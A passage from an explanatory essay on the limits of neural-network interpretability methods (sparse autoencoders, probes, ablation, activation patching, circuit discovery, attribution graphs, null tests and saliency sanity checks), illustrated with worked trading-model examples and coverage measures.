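| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
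| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures are worse than ordinary rewording would produce. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations from all the paraphrases, drew the smallest box that contained them, and searched inside it for the point that changed the top 20 features most. Some points in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. One sentence was about culturing a laboratory sample, and four of its top eight features concerned biology. The paraphrases made changes as small as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the search found a point in the box where all four features had dropped out.

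A search like this can show that features change, but it can't rule out larger changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used verification software, which follows the entire box through the calculation and proves a limit on the copy's error. For the SAE on GPT-2's layer 1, the proven limit was typically below 1 for every number in the residual stream. An error of that size matters because rewording the sentence changed the residual stream itself by similar amounts. The proven limits grew in later layers, but so did the worst errors found by searching, so loose proofs can't fully explain the growth.

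Retraining an SAE on GPT-2 with the error limit as part of its objective cut the proven limit by about 90%, but the software could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the language model, which changed its next-word prediction on 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. A faithful copy should change when the model's behaviour changes. The table therefore mixes real changes in the model with failures of the copies, and can't be used to rank the copies by faithfulness.

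A news trader could run a simpler version of the test by rewording a headline and checking whether the features or the forecast change. If the features change but the forecast doesn't, an explanation built on those features depends on the wording. The explanation may also depend on which SAE the analyst trained. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same model and data learned different features.

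### Probes and information that the network doesn't use

To use a probe, the analyst chooses a concept and looks for it in the network. For example, to find out whether a trading network represents market stress, the analyst records its activations on 1,000 days and labels each day calm or stressed. The analyst then trains a simple classifier, often logistic regression, to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier predicts well on days it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about stress.

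The network may still make no use of that information. A tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows how this can happen. It takes one number x, which could be last week's return, and has three hidden units:

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)

forecast = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x

A probe on h1 would recover the return perfectly. But h1 has a weight of zero in the forecast, so it cannot affect a trade.

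*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), a review of how interpretability methods fail, cites evidence that probes pick up information that a trained network merely carries over from its input. If a trading network receives the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, its first layers will probably contain a good measure of market stress whether or not its forecasts depend on it. Probes can even succeed on networks with random weights.

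### Ablation and backup components

A researcher can test whether a part of the network matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value on another input. The researcher then records how the network's output changes. Ablation gives the right answer for the three-unit network. Setting h1 or h2 to zero changes nothing, while setting h3 to zero eliminates the forecast.

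Ablation can miss a part that has a backup. In the standard example, GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts how earlier researchers found attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had been mostly inactive began copying the name instead. Another team observed the same effect in whole layers and named it the hydra effect.

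Suppose two units in a trading network both compute the same volatility estimate, and the next layer uses whichever value is larger. Removing either unit changes nothing, so an analyst who tests units one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both would take volatility out of the forecast. Testing pairs would reveal this, but a network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs. A third unit may also compute the same estimate, in which case removing any two would still change nothing.

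Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. If a unit's value is always near 5 on real data, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike anything in their training. The forecast may then change a lot just because that input is unusual. Using the unit's average instead of zero helps only partly. Overwriting one predictor while leaving related ones unchanged causes the same problem.

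### Patching and the dormant pathway

Activation patching avoids some of this damage by using values from a real run of the network. Makelov and colleagues explain it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on that prompt and saves one component's activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations in place of the component's own. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component seems to carry the landmark's location.

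Because networks spread concepts over many neurons, researchers also patch along a single direction v and leave everything else alone. With A as the saved run and B as the new one, the patched activations are:

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Here v has length 1, and v·h measures how far the activations h extend along v. Researchers often use an optimizer to search for the direction v whose patch changes the output in the desired way.

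In the three-unit network, suppose last week's return is 1 and the saved run had a return of 5. Patching h3 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the forecast becomes 5. Patching along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the forecast is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch works by using the variation in h1 to make h2 nonzero. Deleting both units would leave every forecast unchanged, because h1 has no effect on the forecast and h2 is zero on every real input. An analyst who tried only the second patch would wrongly conclude that h1 and h2 carry the return to the forecast.

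Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model now tended to prefer the wrong name. Replacing all the activations of the MLP in layer 8 raised the preference by 8%, but patching one optimized direction within the same MLP reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that can't reach the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same correction.

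Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They applied the correction to h3 in the three-unit network, which everyone agrees is a right answer, and the patch lost 80% of its effect. With returns of 1 and 5, it moved the forecast only to 1.8. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the optimized direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

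Wu and colleagues are right that the correction alone can't show whether a direction is genuine. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the labels in their toy network are artificial, since describing the hidden units differently swaps the roles of the directions. Still, if patching a small part of a component has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, the small part may not be what the network normally uses. A dormant pathway works well enough for steering a model, but it is a poor basis for predicting how the model behaves when nobody is patching it.

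### Circuits that fit equally well

A circuit is a small subnetwork that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. To find one, they represent the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the routes between them as edges. They pick a task, collect examples, and look for a small set of edges that can still do the task. ACDC, an early automated method, tries removing edges one after another and keeps those whose removal hurts performance. Faster methods estimate every edge's importance from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change. The newest methods learn an on-off switch for every edge at once.

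*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure for finding circuits assumes, without testing it, that the network handles every example in the same way. The procedure averages each edge's importance over all the examples and returns one circuit. If a trading model followed momentum in calm markets and bet on reversals in stressed ones, applying the procedure to a year of mixed days would yield a single circuit for two different rules.

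Many circuits can fit even a single rule. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network so small that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The earlier momentum-and-reversal model uses the same logic. It sells when exactly one of "the stock rose" and "the market is calm" is true.

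They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly. They then counted the ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, for about 45,500 explanations in all. Many are incompatible, because XOR can be computed in more than one way. For example, "either input is on, and not both" gives the same answer as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first", but through different intermediate steps.

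Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a recipe and looking for neurons that behaved like its steps when patched. They found 159 perfect matches across two recipes, with some for each. In larger versions of the experiment, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, so a large model that uses its capacity fully might have fewer than a toy model.

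Chen, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-2 also has more than one subnetwork that can do the Mary and John task by itself. They searched for one, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet each got every example right. The researchers also found 20 such subnetworks, as well as one with just three edges, none of which was essential.

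It isn't clear that GPT-2 normally uses any of these subnetworks. The search chose from about 32,500 edges and tested each subnetwork with the rest of the model switched off, which never happens in ordinary use. With that much freedom, an optimizer might assemble a working subnetwork instead of finding an existing one. The second subnetwork also isn't simply a spare for the first. When the researchers removed the first and ran everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though most of the second was still in place. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers a less artificial reason for the variety: networks sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel.

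Méloux and colleagues ask whether this matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control a model may accept any explanation that works. For XOR that is reasonable, because there are only four inputs and every perfect circuit gets all four right. But a trading network has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. Two circuits that agree on five years of data may disagree on the next unusual day, and it is hard to tell which would be right. The choice of circuit also matters to a trader who wants to change the model by hand during a crisis, because editing one circuit may do nothing if the network can produce the same forecast through another.

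### What researchers have done inside financial models

Most of the public work in finance applies SAEs to general-purpose language models. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) applied one to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They had a language model write texts on 46 economic topics and assigned each feature to the topic whose texts activated it most strongly and selectively. This left 7,278 of the 131,072 features.

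To check the labels, the researchers artificially increased some features and observed the output. When they increased the features for derivatives, the model answered a neutral request for three financial concepts with words like "option" and "straddle". Increasing a risk-aversion feature moved the model smoothly from a risky investment towards a safe one, whereas asking the model to be more risk-averse produced sudden jumps. In another test, two projects carried the same risk but one was worth more. Increasing the feature never changed the model's choice of the better project, but strongly worded requests for caution eventually made it choose the worse one.

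These tests show that the features can control the model, which a probe could not show, but the dormant pathway illustrates why the model may not rely on the same features when nobody is adjusting them. One of the paper's examples also benefits from hindsight. Gemma wrongly forecast that the three-month Treasury bill rate would rise during the 2008 crisis, and the researchers corrected this by increasing a feature for quantitative easing. They already knew the rate had fallen, so they knew which correction to look for.

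The paper also uses the features to predict stock returns from company news. A portfolio based on all 7,278 features had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, against 3.67 for one based on the language model's ordinary activations. Both ratios are extraordinarily high. If any of the news was published before the language model's training data was collected, that data may include what happened to the stocks. This would raise both ratios, so the comparison between them is more informative than either ratio alone. It suggests that using readable features need not reduce accuracy.

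*Beyond the black box* (Bochman, 2026) summarizes a talk by Hariom Tatsat of Barclays' quantitative AI team. The team took about 200 SAE features from ten years of headlines and trained a classifier on them to predict whether prices would go up or down. Important features included company names and ticker symbols. That could be a warning sign, since a classifier can score well by learning which companies did well in that decade. The summary describes the work as promising but early, and gives no accuracy figure.

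These studies all look inside models that read text, but *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) examines one that reads prices. The researchers trained a Mamba network with about 5.7 million weights on 50 large US stocks from 2004 to 2025 to forecast returns five days ahead. A Mamba network processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running internal state. They then trained an SAE on each of the network's six layers.

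In an earlier version of the study, the features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). But the researchers had produced the market labels with a statistical model whose inputs overlapped with the network's, and had also trained the network to predict those labels as a side task. When they removed both the overlapping inputs and the side task, the score fell to 0.398. Logistic regression on the raw inputs scored 0.435, and even an untrained network scored 0.364. With only one of the two flaws present, the score was no more than about 0.40, so checking for just one of them would not have explained the perfect score.

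Roy and colleagues withdrew all five of their original findings, including a supposed circuit for falling markets. They also describe an ablation result that is easy to read too much into. Removing the active features in the last layer increased the forecast error by 0.122, while removing the same number of random features increased it by 0.00002. This shows that the active features affect the forecasts, but the network's R² was about −0.008, so it had no ability to predict returns.

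The paper lists only three earlier studies of this kind in finance, all of language models. Neither these nor the newer studies examine a network that a firm is known to use for trading. A firm has its own models' weights, so it can run any of these methods privately, but it has little reason to publish what the models have learned, because competitors could trade on it.

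## Measuring how much of the model an explanation covers

A firm that inspects its own network gets an explanation of part of it, such as a circuit, a surrogate or a sentence like "the model follows momentum". The firm then needs to measure how much of the network the explanation covers, and the result depends heavily on what the analyst counts. For example, the explanation that held only in quiet months covered 90% of the months but only 26% of the squared size of the forecasts.

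### How to measure coverage

An explanation has to make forecasts of its own before anyone can compare it with the model. A surrogate already does this. An analyst can also turn a sentence into a rule, so "follows momentum" might become 0.9 × last week's return. If nobody can say what the explanation predicts for a new day, it is too vague to have a coverage figure. Otherwise, the analyst can follow these steps:

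1. Fix the inputs. Choose the days and stocks before making any comparison, and leave out those that went into building the explanation.
2. Choose the measure. It could be the direction of each trade, the size of the forecast or the profit, depending on what the firm wants to use the explanation for.
3. Compute the agreement. If f is the model's forecast and g is the explanation's, a common formula is: coverage = 1 − (average of (f − g)²) / (variance of f).
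4. Split the result. Report it separately for winning days, losing days, extreme days and each regime, with the number of days in each group.
5. Study the residual, f − g. Look at the days when it is largest, and check whether it predicts returns.

The formula in step 3 can give a negative score. The quiet-month rule would score −194% if the analyst applied it to every month, because in turbulent months it predicts the opposite of what the model does. The 26% figure assumes that the analyst knows when to stop using the rule.

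An explanation needs to be tested on days that were not used to build it, because it can memorize the days that were. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, imagine an analysis that creates a separate component for every training example, each chosen to reproduce the network's output on that example. The result would match the network perfectly on the training data but reveal nothing about how it works. A trading desk that wrote a separate explanation for each of the last 1,260 days would have the same problem.

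### Covering 95% of the forecasts and none of the profit

Suppose a model's forecast is f = a + b, where a and b are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.95 and 0.05. If an explanation recovers a exactly, then by the formula above it covers 95% of the forecast's variance.

Suppose also that the firm's positions are proportional to the forecast. The profit on each day is then proportional to f × r, where r is the return. If returns average zero, the expected profit is:

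E[f × r] = Cov(a, r) + Cov(b, r)

(If returns had a positive average, there would be another term for the money the firm makes just by holding stocks.) If a is unrelated to returns, the first covariance is zero, so all of the profit comes from b and the explanation covers none of it. This could easily happen if a is an old pattern that other investors' trading has since eliminated and b is one they haven't found.

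Suppose that b has a correlation of 0.1 with returns, all quantities are normally distributed, and the firm's daily profit or loss has a standard deviation of $10,000. The table compares the model with a trader who takes positions based only on a. It groups days by whether the model made or lost money, then divides each group's total by the number of days in both groups combined.

| Average per day | Gained on the model's winning days | Lost on the model's losing days | Profit |
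|---|---|---|---|
| Model (a + b) | $3,296 | $3,072 | $224 |
| Explanation (a) | $3,023 | $3,023 | $0 |

The explanation reproduces 92% of the gains and 98% of the losses, and it gets the direction of the trade right on 93% of days. But it accounts for none of the profit, which is the small difference between large gains and large losses. The full model has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.35. Trading on b alone would raise the ratio to about 1.6, because nearly all of the risk and none of the return comes from a.

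An analyst can measure coverage of the forecasts as precisely as necessary by running the model on more inputs. Measuring coverage of the profit requires actual returns, which are scarce and noisy. With five years of daily data, the estimate of a's average daily profit would have a standard error of about $275, more than the entire model is expected to make in a day. The residual is easier to test because it is a much smaller bet. Its average daily profit of $224 would have a standard error of $63, so an analyst who followed step 5 would probably notice that the unexplained 5% was earning the profit.

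### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Splitting the result, as in step 4, can change the verdict on a well-known explanation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a language model's mistakes as well as its right answers. For each prompt, they compared the answers the model and the circuit chose from a fixed list. Correct agreement is how often the two answers match when the model is right, and error agreement is how often they match when it is wrong.

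They used three groups of tasks:

- GPT-2 small chose between two names in the Mary and John task. It made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts.
- A four-layer network predicted the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, choosing from 14 candidates. It was wrong on about 35% of 10,000 prompts.
- Three newer models (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B) answered multiple-choice science questions, and Llama also did subtraction. These made up six settings from a public benchmark called MIB.

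To test a circuit, researchers have to replace the activity of everything outside it, and the results depend on the replacement values. For the first two tasks, Zhang and colleagues tried average values, values from a different prompt, and constants trained to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's. For the MIB settings, they used values from an altered prompt. The table gives the error agreement on the Mary and John task for a circuit earlier researchers found by hand and for circuits from three automated methods.

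| Circuit | Average values | Values from another prompt | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 15.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ACDC | 11.8% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 41.7% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

With average values, the same four circuits matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly. There are only two possible answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right name instead. The circuit found by hand did this on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. A single average would hide these mismatches because the model's errors are so rare that the circuit still agreed with it on almost 99% of all prompts. The circuit also scored 0.956 on a standard faithfulness measure, on which an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

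Having few errors in the data used to find a circuit may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Gemma was wrong on 38% of the harder science questions used in the search, and a circuit with 1% of the network's edges still matched 80.3% of Gemma's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a separate experiment with ACDC on the Mary and John task, giving errors half of the total weight raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

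Another possibility is that the model makes its mistakes on close calls, where a slight disturbance can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with right answers that had similarly narrow margins. On the Mary and John task, the gap remained. The hand-found circuit matched 94.9% of the close right answers and 14.8% of the close errors. On the harder science questions, a Llama circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the close right answers. Close calls therefore seem to account for the whole gap on the science questions.

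The documentation task also produced an exception. With average values, the EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. But a gap can also shrink because a circuit matches fewer of the right answers. When the researchers switched the hand-found circuit for this task from average values to values from another prompt, its gap fell from 41 points to 8, mostly because its agreement on right answers dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%.

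To find what the hand-found circuit for the Mary and John task was missing, Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads to add back at particular positions in the sentence, and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, these raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised error agreement to 41.3% at most. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name raised it to 20.4% for the same drop in correct agreement, so the improvement from the 63 additions did not come only from making the circuit wrong more often.

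Some of the missing heads carried information about the object in the sentence. If someone "gave a bone to" a friend, the word "bone" could affect which name GPT-2 picked. When the researchers replaced the information from the object's position with information from a prompt about a "snack", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original circuit describes a sensible way to work out who receives the object, but it leaves out the model's partial and less sensible reliance on what the object is, which someone checking the model would want to know about. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation, since a circuit could get the same wrong answers in a different way.

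### The same test on a trading model's losing days

Zhang and colleagues did not test trading models, so applying their method to one extends their work. The natural equivalent of an error is a losing trade, and an explanation reproduces it if it gives the same buy or sell decision as the model. The analyst would report how often the explanation and the model agree on winning trades and how often they agree on losing trades.

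The comparison needs some changes for trading models because losing trades are much more common than GPT-2's errors and mostly come from bad luck. In the a + b example, the model loses on about 49% of days. The explanation agrees with the model's direction on 92% of winning days and 93% of losing days, so comparing the two doesn't reveal that anything is missing. It would be more useful to compare the largest losses, such as the worst 5% of days, with winning days on which the model's forecasts were equally large. Matching the size of the forecasts matters, as matching close calls does, because a small forecast can easily change sign.

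If the explanation matches the model on the big winning trades but not on the big losing ones, something it leaves out is probably contributing to the losses. The trades it predicts would then look more profitable than the model's real trades, and a risk manager who relied on it would underestimate the firm's future losses.

### Explaining the parts and explaining how they combine

Someone can explain every part of a model and still not know what the model will do. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) distinguishes structural coverage, where an explanation accounts for every part, from compositional coverage, where it also accounts for how the parts combine. Its example is a medical model in which one part computes a risk from age and another from blood pressure. Understanding both parts isn't enough to know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them.

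In a trading model, how the parts combine could determine whether the firm buys or sells. Suppose one part gives a stock a momentum score of +2 and another gives the market a stress score of −1. If the model adds the scores, the forecast is +1 and the firm buys, but if it multiplies them, the forecast is −2 and the firm sells.

A simple rule for combining the parts may not help much if there are too many parts. Merry and colleagues consider a regression with 10,000 inputs. Each coefficient is easy to explain, and "they all add up" correctly describes how they combine, but nobody could use that to understand a forecast. They contrast this with PREDICT, a heart-disease model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. They explain each predictor, then four groups of predictors, and finally how the groups produce the patient's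 risk.

A combination counts as explained if the intended audience understands and accepts the explanation, so two firms could reach different verdicts on the same model. Merry and colleagues also warn against relying on statements like "90% of the model is explained", because it is hard to know in advance which part is the most important to explain. Relying on such a figure can go badly wrong, as in the a + b model.

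### Why an attribution graph can't stand in for the model

The most ambitious attempts to explain how the parts of a language model combine use attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the AI company Anthropic's method in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later one. For a single prompt, they then drew a graph that connects the words of the prompt to the active features, and the features to the model's next word. Each connection shows how strongly one item directly affected another. Error nodes in the graph represent whatever the transcoder did not reproduce.

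Such a graph can't be run on a new input, although it looks like a wiring diagram. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that you can't even compute the model's output on the original input from the graph alone, because the graph records how much one item influenced another on that occasion but not the function that connects them. They apply this criticism to their own graphs and say that they have not yet fully explained the behaviours they studied.

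Suppose an analyst draws a graph of the model f = x1 × x2 for a calm day after a 4% rise, holding the market state fixed at calm. The graph correctly shows that last week's return contributes +4 to that day's forecast, but it doesn't show that the same return would contribute −4 in a stressed market.

Anthropic's method holds the model's attention patterns fixed in a similar way, so its graphs can't show why the model moved information from one word to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but it left out the interesting part, which was how the model determined that 1945 was correct. In another case, the model refused a malware request disguised with erratic capital letters. The researchers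 couldn't trace why, because almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes.

The graphs are still useful for suggesting experiments. Ameisen and colleagues switched features off in the original model, and the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. They also disturbed both the model and the copy that the graph describes. The two responses were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

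### How much circuit tracing explains today

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), estimates that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It adds that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is a rough judgement about prompts the researchers chose, so it may not apply to ordinary use of the model.

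Ameisen and colleagues provide some less subjective figures. When they replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with the transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They also give each graph two scores. The completeness score measures how much of the influence on each node comes from something other than an error node. The replacement score is the share of the influence from the prompt to the output that never passes through an error node. A high replacement score is harder to achieve because errors accumulate. If three steps in a row each get 90% of their influence from features, completeness is 0.90, but only 73% of the influence reaches the output without passing through an error node.

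One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Removing nodes to make a graph easier to read lowers its coverage. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, while the default version with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues reported newer figures for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers, in *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026). Their best transcoder scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, averaged over 100 prompts. It left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and did worst in the middle layers. Copying the MLP outputs more closely didn't always produce a better graph. Another transcoder they tested left the most variance unexplained, at 32%, but had the second-highest replacement score, which they attributed to its having more active features.

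These scores can't show whether circuit tracing has improved since Anthropic's estimate, because the models and prompts differ and Zhuo and colleagues did not count how many prompts a person could understand. A replacement score of 0.617 means that on an average test prompt, about 62% of the measured influence passed only through features, whether or not anyone could understand those features. It does not mean that the method explains 62% of prompts.

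Both teams also tested only prompts on which the model had predicted the next word correctly. They did this partly to avoid trivial prompts, and it is reasonable for comparing transcoders. But the scores therefore don't cover the model's errors, where Zhang and colleagues found the largest gaps in circuits.

### When partial coverage is enough

Complete coverage isn't necessary for every purpose. One good example can be enough to show that a mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their graph suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that an intermediate step affects the answer, even though the graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin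 and much of the model remained unexplained.

Showing that something is absent from a model requires far more coverage than showing that it is present. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would only slightly weaken the case that the model is dangerous, because the methods could well have missed something. Likewise, if checks of individual trades find no leaked data, that is only weak evidence that a trading model doesn't use any.

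Most claims a trading firm cares about fall somewhere in between. Bushnaq and colleagues faced a similar question about how thoroughly to test the parts they had found in a small language model. Parts that seemed unimportant for a given input should be safe to remove in any combination. A short search for harmful combinations found only ones that did limited damage, but one sixteen times as long found some that changed the output drastically. They suggest an explanation can still be good enough if such failures are unlikely for the changes and inputs its users care about.

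A partial explanation of a trading model can support a claim if the claim specifies the inputs it applies to, the firm can recognize those inputs before it trades, and the unexplained part is too small on those inputs to reverse the conclusion. In the a + b model, these conditions hold for predicting which way the firm will trade. The standard deviation of b is about 0.22, so when a is above 0.45 or below -0.45, its sign matches the sign of the full forecast at least 97% of the time. This happens on about 65% of days. A risk manager could use the explanation to anticipate most of the firm's large positions on those days, but not to work out why the model makes money or notice that it is about to stop making money.

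## Checking that the method finds nothing where there is nothing to find

A coverage score compares an explanation with the model it describes, so it can't show whether the same method would have produced an equally convincing explanation of a network that had learned nothing. An analyst can check this with a null test, which repeats the analysis on a model or dataset known to contain nothing to find. The Mamba study of stock prices included such a test, and the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one.

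### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe a famous null test in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010). They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A typical scan consists of about 130,000 small blocks called voxels, and the software tests each one for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Using a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel, the researchers found apparent activity in a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and in a smaller cluster in its spinal column.

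At that threshold, about one voxel in a thousand passes by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, both clusters disappeared, even after they loosened the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.25. Every major software package already offered such corrections, but about a quarter of the relevant 2008 studies in the journal *NeuroImage* had not used them. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the salmon study with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

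Méloux and colleagues, who named their review of interpretability failures after the salmon, tried something similar on BERT. They gave the network random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged each layer's activations over the words in each sentence. They looked for principal components (the directions along which these averages vary most) that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some components did at p < 0.05, but the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant with it.

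They also trained a simple probe on each layer, and it predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. This can happen without luck, because even a random network gives each word its own fixed pattern of numbers. A sentence containing "terrible" therefore produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this problem, because chance is the wrong baseline for the probe.

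### Comparing with random networks instead of chance

A better comparison is with what the same analysis finds in many random networks. The analyst keeps the architecture and the data, draws new random weights, and reruns everything, including any search for the best layer or feature. After B random networks, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

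Suppose a probe for market stress in a trading network is right on 71% of 1,000 held-out days, half of them calm and half stressed. If the days were independent, that would be 13 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The analyst then trains the same kind of probe on 19 random networks, and two of these probes score 71% or more. The p-value is (1 + 2) / (19 + 1) = 0.15, so there is little evidence that training put the information there.

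Adding the 1s counts the real network as one of the twenty. If training had made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to have any rank, and it would rank in the top three 15% of the time. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is 0.05 with 19 random networks and 0.01 with 99.

Méloux and colleagues used this test on three sets of probes:

- **Sentiment.** On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing. None did significantly better than probes on randomized copies.
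- **Parts of speech.** Probes that sorted words into nouns, verbs and so on passed only in BERT's middle layers, and by much less than a comparison with guessing had suggested.
- **Geography.** Probes tried to recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The null networks kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before any processing, and had random weights after that. The embeddings alone already held some geography (an R² of about 0.12), but the final layers of the trained model held significantly more than the random ones.

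Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. Its lead over the random networks grew in the later layers and might have been statistically significant with more sentences.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

Researchers had found the same problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods by disrupting what the network had learned and checking whether the map changed. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, although it did no better than chance on new images.

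Plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to each pixel, passed both tests, and so did GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed as the weights were destroyed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that people naturally notice edges, so a map of edges looks like a sensible explanation whatever the network is doing.

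Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, gave mixed results. Both multiply the input by some measure of the network's sensitivity to it. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

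Attributions for trades can fail in the same way. Suppose a model has ten inputs, and on one day nine of them move by 1% while oil moves by 20%. If an analyst calculates each input's attribution by multiplying its move by a random weight from a normal distribution, oil gets the largest attribution about 93% of the time. So the explanation "the model was reacting to oil" would look right for almost any model, and the random weights would be equally likely to show oil pushing the forecast up or down.

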